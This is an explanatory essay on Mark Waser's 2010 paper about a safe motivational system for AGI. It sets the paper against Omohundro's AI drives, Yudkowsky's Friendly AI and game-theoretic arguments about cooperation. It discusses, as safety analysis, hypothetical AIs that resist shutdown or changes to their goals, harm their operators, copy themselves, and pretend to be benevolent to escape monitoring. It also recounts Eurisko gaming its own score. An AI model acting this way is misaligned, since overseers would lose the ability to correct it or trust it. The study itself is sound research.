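# Mark Waser's "Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines" (2010)

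## What problem was the paper trying to solve?

*Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (2010), by Mark Waser, is a six-page paper about how an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should choose its goals and actions. An AGI is a machine that can learn and act across at least as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Its motivational system determines what it pursues and avoids, but not how well it does so. Waser proposed a hierarchy with one abstract, unchanging goal at the top that is "optimal for all (including the machines themselves)". The bottom level consists of built-in sensations, emotions and pulls on attention, which are meant to keep the machine's behaviour roughly acceptable when its reasoning is immature or wrong, when it malfunctions, or when someone sabotages it.

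Atlantis Press published the paper in June 2010, on pages 94 to 99 of the proceedings of AGI-10, the third conference on artificial general intelligence. Waser had presented it in Lugano, Switzerland, on 7 March, in a session called "Visions & Ideas" chaired by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Safety was a minority interest at the conference. The programme lists 29 full papers, many of them on cognitive architectures, search and machine learning, and only Waser's mentions safety in its title. At a workshop the next day on roadmaps to AGI, Waser also gave a talk called "Remarks on AGI Ethics", right after one by Roko Mijic on safe goal systems.

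Waser was a regular at these conferences but was not from a university or an AI laboratory. *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Waser, 2008), a paper for the 2009 meeting, gives the address of Books International, a company in Dulles, Virginia. In it, Waser complains that researchers had classified AI by what it is, how it behaves and what it can do, but not by what they want it to do. According to Waser, people who did think about this question were either optimists, who expected a universal problem-solver, or pessimists, who feared that it would treat humanity as one of the problems to be solved.

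Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky had spelled out that fear in detail, and Waser argued with both of them for years. Omohundro described what goes wrong when a capable machine has a carelessly chosen goal, and Yudkowsky proposed a goal to give it instead.

### Omohundro's basic AI drives

Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives" in Memphis on 3 March 2008, at a workshop attached to the first AGI conference. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), takes as its main example a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess. Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it has a goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Omohundro claims that almost any goal will lead such a system to the same few instrumental sub-goals, which it wants because they help with almost any other goal. Omohundro calls these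 sub-goals drives. A later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), makes clear that a system acts on a drive by default, unless something in its design explicitly contradicts it.

Omohundro starts with self-improvement. A chess robot that finds a more efficient search algorithm only has to discover and install it once, and then it plays better in every later game. Few other actions bring benefits for so long. A botched change could do just as much harm, because a version of the robot with slightly different goals could work against its present ones for the rest of its existence. So Omohundro expects such systems to study themselves closely before altering anything, and to write out explicitly any goals that their designers had left implicit in an algorithm. Forbidding self-modification would not help much. If the designers lock the robot out of its own machine code, it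 will treat the lock as another obstacle to winning. If they give it a revulsion towards editing itself, it can build a second machine to run the improved program, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and edit that.

Omohundro expects these changes to make the system more rational, in the economist's sense. Suppose the designers also want the robot to play checkers. It now has to divide its time, and for that it needs a common scale on which to compare the two games. Economists call such a scale a utility function: a number for each outcome, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. Under uncertainty, the agent multiplies the utility U of each possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome given an action a, and adds up the results:

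EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then takes the action with the highest total. According to the expected utility theorem, which Omohundro traces to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, an agent must act as if it were doing this calculation or risk losing resources for nothing. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and fuel. Competitors can profit from such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only the ones that some competitor is exploiting at the time. A machine that can inspect its own design can look for all of them in advance, and has an incentive to remove any that are easy enough to fix.

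This is the most abstract step in the argument and probably the weakest. The theorem defines losses by the agent's own values. A traveller who enjoys driving loses nothing by going round forever, and nobody watching the car could tell the two travellers apart. So the theorem supports only the claim that a system that already has definite preferences about the world, and can rewrite itself, has a reason to pursue them consistently. It does not show that every clever machine will come to consistently maximise something recognisable.

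Such a system also has a reason to keep its preferences. If someone tries to change the robot's utility function so that it values checkers too, the robot will resist, because it would then play less chess. It judges the change by its present function, which gives no value to the pleasure its future self would take in checkers. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own contents, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function is zero. Storing the function might take so much memory that the system would benefit from deleting the parts least likely to matter. More plausibly, an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and reveal this to deter its opponent; Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman. The 2013 restatement adds bargains that a machine might make under pressure. A very poor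 system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and to avoid destruction, a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones.

The next drive is to avoid counterfeit utility, meaning a high score without the thing the score stands for. The robot presumably counts its wins in a memory register. If its designers have told it to make that number as large as possible, the quickest way is to stop playing and increment the register. Omohundro compares this to wireheading, a term from experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button for stimulation and refused food. If the utility function instead refers to games actually won, the robot can work out that raising the counter wins no games, and it has good reason to protect the counter from tampering, including by itself.

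Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built to discover new rules of thumb, gave each rule a score for its worth. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, quotes Lenat's account of a rule that climbed almost to the maximum score of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Lenat eventually had to move a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. The episode fits Omohundro's diagnosis, since the rule raised its score without becoming more valuable. It also suggests that a system able to modify itself won't necessarily have the drive to avoid counterfeits. For that, it needs a goal about the world and a good enough model of the world to distinguish achieving that goal from merely raising its score.

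The robot would protect itself even without a fear of death, because it can't win games once it is unplugged. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if a roboticist unplugs it. Resisting with a one-in-ten chance of success is then worth 100 expected wins, while complying is worth none. The utility function doesn't penalize hurting the roboticist, so if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, permanently stopping that person becomes a sensible sub-goal. The robot can also protect itself less violently by hardening its hardware, or by copying itself to other machines so that no single accident ends its play.

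The remaining drive is to acquire resources and use them efficiently. A chess machine plays better with more computing power, and money buys chess books and tutors. A utility function that counts only wins does not distinguish between buying a computer and breaking into one, or between earning money and robbing a bank. The same pressure applies to machines with other goals, because nearly every goal takes space, time, matter and energy. Omohundro worries less about efficiency, which mostly means less waste. A system should shift resources among its parts until the last unit given to each adds the same amount to expected utility. For example, a chess machine should spend its next hour of computing on endgames if that would win more games than spending it on openings.

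Together, the drives produce a robot that, in the words of the 2008 talk, "will basically behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison is fairly exact, because the robot gives no weight to other people's interests, though it bears nobody any malice. Omohundro's remedy was to build machines with cooperative goals and to surround them with laws and enforcement of the kind that usually keeps human sociopaths from doing harm. Waser accepted that the drives were real instrumental sub-goals but not that sociopathy followed from them. He had argued in a 2008 reply that a machine with enough foresight would see reason to cooperate.

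### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

If the problem is what the utility function leaves out, the natural response is to write a better one. Yudkowsky had been working on that for years at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the term "Friendly AI" for artificial intelligence that, once it is advanced enough to make real-world plans, benefits humans and does not harm them, and continues to do so however far it improves beyond the human level. "Friendly" describes how the machine behaves and does not imply that its designers have copied human friendship instincts into it.

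The second half of that definition rules out designs that depend on the machine not being smart enough to get around them, or on its believing something false, because both conditions fail as the machine improves. Yudkowsky also thinks it prudent to assume that nobody can control such a machine by force, so safety has to come from the machine's own goals.

The design gives those goals a strict order. As Waser later summarised it, Friendliness is the sole super-goal, from which the machine derives all its other goals. Omohundro's drives would still operate, but Friendliness would constrain them. A chess robot built this way would seek electricity only so far as that was good for people, and it would have no reason to resist a shutdown that served them better.

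Deriving an AI's goals from one super-goal also means that its programmers don't have to foresee every situation. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where politics has split over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. The programmers of a Friendly traffic controller therefore don't need to give it a rule about left and right. If its goal is to reduce accidents, it can find out which side is safer and send the cars there.

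But accident statistics can settle few moral disputes, and Yudkowsky wanted a truly perfect Friendly AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was. To meet that standard, the programmers have to direct the machine to something that could correct their own best description of good behaviour, rather than just telling it to follow that description.

Three years later, Yudkowsky proposed an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which updates the part of the theory that defines Friendliness. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The machine is to act on those idealised wishes where they agree, rather than on whatever people ask for today.

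The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) uses an example to show the difference between a decision and a volition. Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A respects his decision but doesn't help him. To help, they have to work out what Fred would choose if he knew what they know. Under CEV, a machine would have to do this for all of humanity, on every question, and extrapolate people's ideals and characters as well as their knowledge. Waser doubted that such a diverse species would yield a coherent set of goals, and he also objected to the goal structure.

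Omohundro's argument gives any such proposal some help. If a machine tends to protect its utility function, then one that starts out Friendly has a reason to stay Friendly while it rewrites everything else about itself. But the same tendency would protect a bad goal just as strongly, so the designers have to choose a good one before the machine is strong enough to refuse correction. The protection is also incomplete. Omohundro's exceptions include machines that trade away part of their goals under threat, and Eurisko shows how a program can go wrong without being threatened. The problem is therefore to decide which top goal a machine should have and explain why it would keep that goal once it could change itself.

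## How is the proposed motivational system meant to work?

Waser tried to solve both parts of that problem at once. He gave the machine a top-level goal that he thought it would have its own reasons to keep, because the goal serves the machine as well as everyone else. He then added safeguards that should still work when the machine reasons badly about that goal. He had published a precursor, *A Safe Ethical System for Intelligent Machines*, in 2009, and was still revising the ideas in a 2014 paper on a "seed" self, a machine that starts with a minimal set of abilities and learns the rest. Many of the concrete details come from that later paper, so he may not have had them in mind in 2010.

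### The goal at the top

Waser describes the super-goal as abstract, invariant and optimal for all. An abstract goal is not tied to a particular outcome, such as winning a chess game, so the machine has to work out what the goal requires in each situation. An invariant goal stays the same while the machine rewrites its other goals.

"Optimal for all" is harder to define. Suppose a decision affects two people and a machine. One option gives each of them 5 units of whatever they want, and another gives them 12, 4 and 2 (the numbers are invented). The second has a higher total, 18 rather than 15, but leaves two of the three worse off. A designer who adds up benefits will choose the second option and one who protects the worst-off will choose the first, yet both could sincerely say they were aiming at what is best for all.

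In 2014 Waser made the top level more definite by borrowing a definition of morality from the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who describes its function as "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". Under this definition, the machine has to maintain a kind of conduct rather than maximise a quantity. Exact calculation therefore matters somewhat less, because people can live together under several ways of dividing things. But the definition still permits too much, since a rigid caste system can also suppress selfishness and keep people cooperating.

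Waser wanted this morality to cover every self, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. He therefore proposed replacing CEV, which covers only humanity, with "CEV-Self". He reads Yudkowsky as expecting a Friendly machine to save humanity no matter how many other civilisations it has to sacrifice. Waser thought this would give humans a reputation for being selfish and immoral, which would endanger them more in the long run than treating others well.

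Waser objects to people designing a machine's goal around their own needs because such a goal leaves the machine out. If the machine has interests of its own, it then has a reason to get round the goal. He still has people choose a goal and fix it permanently, which may seem to contradict his objection, but this goal is meant to serve the machine's interests too. If he is right that cooperation is in the machine's interest, it has much less reason to get round the goal.

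This answer only works for a machine that has interests apart from its top goal. A machine that wanted only human welfare would not feel cheated by a goal that ignored its own. Waser is committed to giving the machine such interests because he wants to build a self with its own intentions. He argues that a program with borrowed intentions, such as an expert system, breaks down outside the narrow world its programmers specified. Yudkowsky preferred to think of a Friendly AI as a very powerful optimisation process rather than a self, and the question of fairness to the machine hardly arises for such a system.

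### From derived goals to reflexes

The next level down contains the goals that help an agent achieve almost anything else. Waser's 2014 list consists of self-improvement, rationality, preventing counterfeit utility, survival, efficiency in getting and using resources, community, and reproduction. Most of these are Omohundro's drives under other names, but Waser added community. An agent that pursued the rest only for itself would closely resemble Omohundro's chess robot. Waser uses the list to judge actions morally by asking how they affect the ability of *other* individuals to fulfil these same goals. Stealing someone's tools, for example, would score badly because it reduces the owner's efficiency and perhaps their chances of survival.

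To score an action this way, a machine has to predict its consequences. Waser holds that consequences are what ultimately matter, but that nobody can predict them reliably enough, so rules must often take their place. The machine can get these rules from the scoring by working out the average effect of a kind of action over many cases. It then uses that average to judge whether the action is an acceptable way of getting a particular result.

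The enforcing biases are at the bottom of the system. In 2010 Waser called them "sensations, emotions, and attentional effects" and modelled them on humans and simpler animals. Morgan J. Waser, who by 2014 shared Mark Waser's affiliation with the Digital Wisdom Institute, describes the natural version in more detail in *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System* (2014). On this account, living things choose what to do through reflexes, desires and goals. Reflexes take no thought, as when a plant turns towards the light or a person jumps at a loud noise. Desires are short-sighted and emotional, as when a hungry animal looks for food. Goals need planning. An animal with all three can act at once when speed matters and think again when its first response isn't working.

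Waser also traces particular feelings to particular drives. Pain, fear, hunger and thirst serve self-preservation, and greed serves the drive for resources. The list for community is the longest, with empathy, love, loneliness, gratitude, trust and pity. Someone building a cooperative machine would presumably start with the feelings on that list and be wary of copying greed.

### Why reasoning needs a backstop

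Waser named five conditions under which the biases should keep a machine's behaviour roughly correct: uncertainty, immaturity, error, malfunction and sabotage. A bias needs different properties to help with each.

Under uncertainty, the machine has the right goal but a poor forecast. Waser argues that people's inability to predict the long term cripples their reasoning, while evolution has tuned their emotions over an enormous number of cases. An emotional bias can let an individual draw on those cases in a situation they know little about. Waser mentions an exception for emotions that still respond to conditions long past. This matters more for a machine, because its emotions will not have had comparable testing unless its designers find a substitute for evolution.

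An immature machine has to act before it has learned why cooperation is worthwhile. Waser believed that sociability eventually prevails, but he conceded in 2014 that a badly designed, insufficiently evolved intelligence "could easily be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem". Built-in sympathy would lead the machine to cooperate before it understands the reasons, much as a small child can be upset by another child's crying without any theory of ethics.

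Error is a separate problem, in which the machine thinks about the question but reaches the wrong answer. Waser cites the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who propose that human reasoning evolved for argument and group decisions rather than to help individuals decide well on their own. If so, clever people are also good at justifying what they already wanted to do. A machine might have the same fault without the same evolutionary history. An aversion to breaking promises would then be useful because a good argument does not remove it.

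To guard against malfunction and sabotage, the bias also has to survive whatever damaged the rest of the machine. If the aversion to harming people relies on the same corrupted records as the planning system, both will fail, so the bias needs its own inputs and protection. Waser's 2014 proposal would provide some of that protection by giving the machine moral emotions that it can't modify, just as people can't modify theirs. He points out that guilt and shame usually save people from addiction and greed because people can't edit them away.

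### One decision, followed through the levels

In an invented example, a machine runs a laboratory that shares a bank of batteries with a clinic. One night it could drain the batteries to finish an important experiment early, which would serve its goals of self-improvement and efficiency.

The lowest level acts first. The design pulls the machine's attention to anyone who would lose by a plan, so it notices the clinic, and something like guilt makes the plan less attractive before the machine has calculated anything. Then it does calculate. Finishing early is worth 10 units to everyone concerned, while a power cut during an emergency at the clinic would cost 1,000. The machine puts the chance of an emergency at 0.5%, which gives

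10 − (0.005 × 1,000) = +5

and that favours draining the batteries. But suppose that in past cases where someone drained a shared supply without asking, serious harm followed 3% of the time. The average score for that kind of action is then 10 − (0.03 × 1,000) = −20. The machine would need a good reason to trust its own forecast over this record, especially as the forecast happens to permit what it already wanted. The super-goal points the same way, since taking a shared resource without asking is the sort of selfishness it exists to regulate. So the machine asks the clinic, or waits until morning.

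Suppose an intruder has altered the records to show that the clinic has closed. The forecast harm drops to zero, and the rule about shared supplies no longer seems to apply. A reluctance to drain batteries that somebody was using yesterday might still make the machine telephone first. But the reluctance would be just as strong if a fire broke out and the machine needed all the power for the water pumps. In a fire, it should drain the batteries immediately, but a bias it could not override would stop it.

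### The dispute over a single point of failure

Every sub-goal in Yudkowsky's structure depends on Friendliness, the top goal, so no independent desire can compete with it. But this also leaves the machine with no independent reason to object if the top goal is wrong.

In 2014, Waser argued further that the structure would work only if nobody outside interfered with it, the top goal were guaranteed not to contradict itself, and the programming prevented anything from supplanting that goal by accident or malice. Engineers would call this dependence on one goal a single point of failure. Even with these guarantees, and with Haidt's morality as the goal, he would consider the lack of diversity far too dangerous.

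Yudkowsky proposed a machine that could correct errors in its own goals. Waser quotes his warning that closing the goal system to changes will not work "in the long term". According to *Creating Friendly AI*, the Alignment Forum's page on the theory, an ordinary goal system can correct mistaken sub-goals by learning more, but a structurally Friendly one can also overcome its programmers' errors in the super-goal, the goal system's structure and the philosophy behind it. The theory also includes a safeguard called a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the machine to delay a rapid rise in its abilities until they have caught up.

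Self-repair is a reasonable response to badly written goals but a weaker one to sabotage, because an attacker who damages the mechanism for correcting goals also disables self-repair.

Waser's evidence for keeping some part of a machine out of its own reach is Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko. One of its rules raised its own score by taking credit for other rules' discoveries. Lenat moved some code out of the rules' reach because they had full access to the program and could also have changed any safeguard he wrote into it. Waser also quotes a second failure, from what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", in which Eurisko produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, that rule was one of the first to be deleted, which ended the problem.

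Both episodes support Waser's claim that unrestricted self-modification is dangerous, and the first suggests that a small protected core can help. They don't refute Yudkowsky's warning, which was about the long term. Eurisko didn't understand why Lenat had protected the code or plan a way round the protection, but a much more capable machine might do both.

The same objections apply to Waser's own design. His super-goal is also a single goal at the top, and because it is invariant, any mistake its designers make in it is permanent. Forbidding edits to the goal is not enough to keep it invariant. In a blog post, Ben Goertzel (2008) used the term "goal drift" for what happens when a system revises its code for other reasons and inadvertently ends up with different goals. A machine could keep the words "optimal for all" and still gradually change its idea of who belongs to "all". Goertzel offered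 some speculative ways to formalise the problem but did not claim to have solved it.

One reply in the LessWrong discussion *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* (2011) argues that a machine built to maximise utility will treat any rule that restricts it as an obstacle, and that a smart enough machine will find a way past. Whether this objection applies to a protected emotion such as guilt depends on whether the designers make guilt part of what the machine values. If they do, the machine has a reason to protect its guilt, as Omohundro (2008) expected machines to protect their utility functions in general. If guilt only restrains its pursuit of other things, the machine has a reason to build a second machine without guilt. The comparison with humans doesn't settle the matter, since people who cannot delete their guilt still drink to dull it or avoid the person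 they have wronged.

Even so, a second layer is worth having. Suppose the super-goal and the biases each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together only 1% of the time. But if the same designers misunderstand cooperation in the same way at both levels, both could fail together as much as 10% of the time. The hierarchy helps most when its levels fail independently, and deriving all of them from one idea of morality makes that less likely.

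### Measurement, conflicts and implementation

Waser's moral score needs weights that he does not provide. His 2014 list includes no way to weigh one person's survival against another's self-improvement, and he left the values of diversity and justice for future work. The score also needs a rule for counting individuals. If the machine adds up effects on every self, a self that makes a thousand copies of itself greatly increases the weight of its own interests.

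Waser argued that an individual of peerless power, efficiency, size and speed does a community far more harm than good, and he proposed an unbreakable emotional rule that no self will want to be without peer. This is one of the few biases he describes concretely. A machine that followed the rule would still have to know how to compare its power with others', and whether to hold itself back or help them catch up.

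The design also needs a way to settle disagreements between levels. Waser says that people's reasoning can override their moral sense, and that this reasoning may be wiser or may be deceitful. For machines, he wanted emotions that could overrule any calculating rationality. Letting emotions win is right when an intruder has corrupted the machine's reasoning, but wrong when the laboratory is on fire. The machine can't just use reasoning to tell which case it is in, because its reasoning may be what has failed.

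Waser observes that reflexes, desires and goals often conflict, but gives no procedure for ranking them. The paper relates the drives to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people generally have to meet their physical needs to some extent before they attend to safety, and safety before belonging. A machine that used this order to settle conflicts would put self-preservation ahead of community, which would recreate the problem of the chess robot that resists being unplugged.

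Designers would also have to build the emotions. For guilt to stop the machine from draining the batteries, some mechanism must recognise that the machine is about to take something others depend on. A simple detector, such as a block on using more than half the charge, would be easy to protect, but it would miss most harms and sometimes prevent good actions. A better detector would have to understand clinics, ownership and consent. It would probably have to learn about them, and could then make many of the same mistakes as the reasoning it was meant to correct.

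## Does self-interest give a powerful machine a reason to cooperate?

Waser's top goal is secure only if cooperating with people really is in the machine's interest, and Omohundro's chess robot seems to do better by ignoring them. When Waser proposed the goal in 2010, he had already given reasons for expecting a machine to accept it. Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, a paper for a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, replied to Omohundro directly, and he restated the reply in 2014. Put together from those two texts, the argument runs as follows:

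1. Other agents can help or hinder almost anything a machine wants to do. In 2008 Waser called mass cooperation "the best way to survive and thrive".
2. A machine with enough foresight will realise that it can disregard others only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". This is also from 2008, in the wording of the 2014 restatement.
3. Humans pursue goals and are social anyway, so a goal-seeking mind does not have to be a sociopath. Waser offered humans as an "existence proof" in 2008.
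4. Cooperation therefore belongs among the instrumental sub-goals, alongside survival and resources. Waser's 2014 list includes it under the name "community".

Waser concluded that any sufficiently advanced intelligence is *guaranteed* to take the villagers into account. Goertzel, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, reads him as holding, on evidence from evolution, human history and the economics of cooperation, that Friendly AI is essentially inevitable.

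The third premise is an existence proof, so it shows only that a goal-seeking mind can be social, which Omohundro never denied. He said that machines would behave like sociopaths *without explicit goals to the contrary*. Humans have something very like such goals, because evolution gave them sympathy, shame and a need for company. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a member of a social species might well care about loyalty or reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about either for its own sake. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on the first two premises.

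### Is community a basic drive?

Mark Waser's 2010 paper describes what a machine would gain from community. Members of a group can trade resources, are safer in numbers, and can specialise, which lets the community be good at everything even though no individual is. Someone who cheats the group for a temporary advantage risks losing all of this. Waser argues that Omohundro's account leaves out this drive toward community, and that a machine which understood it would have little reason to take over.

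In his February 2009 talk *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro asked whether new technologies would lead to more cooperation or more conflict, and proposed using a better understanding of both to design beneficial systems. He and Waser disagree about whether designers have to build cooperation in or whether a clever machine will find it by itself.

Bostrom defines a convergent instrumental value as one that is useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Community easily meets the first condition, since a chess player, a paperclip maker and a cancer researcher can all use allies. It meets the second less well, because the value of allies depends on what they can offer or threaten. A machine with weak neighbours may have no use for their goodwill, though it would still have a use for electricity.

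Ben Goertzel raised this problem within a week of the symposium. Waser had claimed that ethical behaviour is an attractor, a state that societies tend to move towards once they are near it. Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, thought this plausible for agents of roughly equal ability. An oppressed human underclass can eventually revolt because its members are about as capable as their oppressors once the social order breaks down. But if one group is vastly more capable, Goertzel saw no reason why the two groups should end up treating each other well. He thought it easier to argue that each group would behave ethically towards its own members and the stronger would exploit the weaker.

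Waser answered in the comments that slavery had ended because it was economically worse than cooperation in the long run, not because the slaves revolted. Goertzel replied that slaves had never really been less capable than their owners, so the example did not cover the case he was worried about. That seems right, and the example has another problem. Slavery lasted for a very long time, and if oppression is unprofitable only over centuries, that does little to protect the people living under it.

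### How strength changes the calculation

An example with invented payoffs shows how much depends on relative power. Suppose a machine and a human community play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses every round whether to cooperate with the other or exploit it. The machine gets 3 in any round where both cooperate. If it exploits a cooperating community, it gets 5 in that round, but the community punishes it from then on and it gets only 1 per round.

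The machine counts each round at a fraction w of the round before. A machine has a high w if it cares about the future and expects the relationship to continue. Its two totals are then:

Cooperate throughout: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

Exploit once and take the punishment: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)

Cooperation is worth at least as much when

w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Waser's argument is strongest when self-interest alone is enough to make a machine cooperate. A machine with w = 0.9, for example, gets 30 from cooperating and 14 from exploiting, so it cooperates even without affection for the villagers.

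If the machine is strong enough to weaken the punishment, it might still get 2.5 per round after betraying the community. The threshold then rises to (5 − 3) / (5 − 2.5) = 0.8. The machine with w = 0.9 still cooperates, but its advantage from doing so falls from 16 points to 2.5. If it can get 3 per round after the betrayal, the threshold reaches 1, and no weight below 1 is enough to make it cooperate, because it does as well alone as it did with partners and keeps the extra gain from the first betrayal.

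Once the villagers can't stop the machine, more foresight doesn't give it a reason to cooperate. A short-sighted machine might cooperate because it wrongly expects them to stop it, but a far-sighted one would see that they can't. In Waser's second premise, intelligence makes a machine notice retaliation. But intelligence is also likely to make the machine better at surviving retaliation, which weakens its reason to cooperate.

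The model also doesn't show that cooperation will start. If each side expects the other to exploit it no matter what, exploiting is the best response for both, and they can stay hostile indefinitely. Goertzel similarly pointed out that a society can have several attractors, and ethics may be only one of them.

### Fox and Shulman's three routes

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman turn the problem of unequal power into a general objection. They consider three ways in which greater intelligence might make an AI treat people better, and argue that each is insufficient or unlikely unless designers prepare for it.

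On the direct route, as in the calculation above, the machine helps people because it gets something back or avoids being hurt. Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) summarises a lecture in which Fox said that this kind of benevolence depends on other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward. A machine is completely free only if it escapes all three pressures, but weakness in one can undermine the others. For example, people can't punish a theft they never discover, even if they are well armed.

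Fox's example was the way humans treat animals, especially horses. Lincoln Cannon, a writer on transhumanism, replied that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests a more hopeful trend. That may be true, but the movement does little to support Waser's argument from self-interest. Campaigners want better treatment for horses because they care about them, not because they fear what the horses will do.

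On the second route, the machine acquires a lasting disposition to be benevolent because having one is useful. Bostrom notes that an agent may miss good deals if partners don't trust it to keep its promises, so it might adopt keeping them as a final goal and let the partners verify the change. This looks like the most promising version of Waser's argument, although it isn't quite the one he gave. A machine could make this commitment while it is weak and needs people, and the commitment would still hold after the machine had become strong. In the illustration, it would make the promise while exploitation still left it with 1 per round and keep it after that number had risen above 3.

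For that to work, people need to be able to check the machine's goals while they can still refuse to deal with it. Otherwise it can get the same benefits by pretending. The promise also has to cover the right things, because a machine can permanently commit to paying its suppliers without committing to leave everybody else alone.

The remaining route is for the machine to come to value human welfare for its own sake. People sometimes change this way, starting out kind because it benefits them and ending up caring about kindness itself. LessWrong's wiki article on benevolence, which Fox lists in *AI Risk* as one of his own writings, calls such a change unlikely in a powerful AGI. Replacing an instrumental value with a final one changes the machine's goals, and Omohundro argues that changing goals usually makes the present ones harder to achieve. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence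 could in principle go with almost any final goal, so making the machine more intelligent would not by itself cause this change.

Cannon doubted that a mind with such inflexible goals would be superintelligent, since existing minds and programs have competing goals and adjust to context. He also asked whether a machine could win at chess after destroying everything that makes chess possible. It probably couldn't, but that only gives it a reason to preserve boards and opponents. It could still take away the opponents' freedom or replace them with machines. Cannon still agreed with Fox that people should engineer benevolence into such a system rather than wait for it to emerge.

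### Waser's replies

By 2014 Waser had a different answer to Fox and Shulman, one that did not depend on anyone being able to threaten the machine. Citing Scott Page's 2008 book *The Difference*, on how diversity improves groups, he claimed that many diverse minds are better than a single immense one, and that sociability would therefore always *eventually* become a stronger drive than sociopathy. He also thought that a very large single mind would struggle to coordinate its parts.

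In the illustration, this reply amounts to a higher reward for cooperation. Suppose the machine gets 3 per round after betraying people, but people's different ways of thinking raise its payoff from working with them to 4. The threshold falls to (5 − 4) / (5 − 3) = 0.5, and cooperation is again in the machine's interest, even though nobody can punish it effectively. So the reply is a good one if the benefit is big enough.

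But the benefit comes from diversity, not from humans in particular. A machine that wanted varied colleagues could presumably build them, and might prefer them to people, who think much more slowly. Waser would have to show that humans contribute something those colleagues can't. A mixed group also outperforms its best member only on some problems. A chess grandmaster, for example, gains little from consulting a hundred beginners, however varied their ideas.

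Waser's own examples make the claim harder to believe. He describes today's largest problems as immense corporations legally required to behave like sociopaths and governments captured by small groups of selfish people. If he is right, large and powerful agents can do well for decades in a diverse society without becoming more sociable.

Someone defending Waser could add that no machine can be sure of staying the strongest, an argument the 2014 paper does not make. A dominant machine might get 3.5 in each round after a betrayal, or 1 if somebody stronger has appeared and punishes it. If it puts the chance of punishment in any later round at 40%, it expects 2.5 on average, and the threshold is back at 0.8. But if it puts the chance at 20% or less, it expects at least 3 and has no reason to cooperate. The stronger newcomer would also have to care how the machine had treated humans. And a machine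 worried about future rivals could decide to prevent them from appearing, perhaps by taking control of the people able to build them.

Thompson (2025) makes an argument similar to Waser's but more careful, using the economics of rulers and their subjects. Thompson models an artificial superintelligence that wants to acquire things and is not aligned with human interests. If people can flee to rival superintelligences, competition restrains it. If it has a monopoly, it has what economists call an encompassing interest in human output, because it takes a share of everything people produce and so loses by ruining them. If it has no long-term stake, people can withhold future output, which gives it a reason to trade on credit rather than steal.

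The model is a better answer to the question about puny humans than the threat of pitchforks is, because the monopolist holds back even without fear of revolt. But it has this reason to hold back only if humans produce something worth taking. A machine that could get more from the same land and energy by replacing humans would have no interest in their output. Even where the model works, Thompson's result is only that the machine stops short of *full* predation. A rational autocrat may leave its subjects alive and productive while taking a great deal from them, which is far from a goal that is optimal for all.

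Waser conceded that a poorly designed machine could be sociopathic for long enough to do harm, because his belief in the eventual triumph of sociability was "anything but a consensus". This inference is sensible, since if thoughtful people can examine the case for cooperation and reject it, a machine can too, at least for a while. Even if sociability eventually wins, there is no limit on how much harm the machine does in the meantime. Waser concluded that people's moral sense, not their rationality, holds them in check, so he wanted to build unalterable emotions into the machine. But this also means abandoning the idea that foresight alone will make a machine safe in time.

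### Experiments with language models

Researchers can now test a small part of this by having AI models play the games. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They ran each model 100 times on each of six economic games.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players has 100 points and can keep them or give them to the other, who receives double. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its points away in 95 of 100 trials, and its reasoning model o1 did so in only 16. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them away in 96 trials, and its reasoning version in 3. The researchers also tested GPT-4o with and without reasoning in a public goods game, where four players can contribute to a pot that is doubled and split equally. It contributed in 96% of trials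 when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning.

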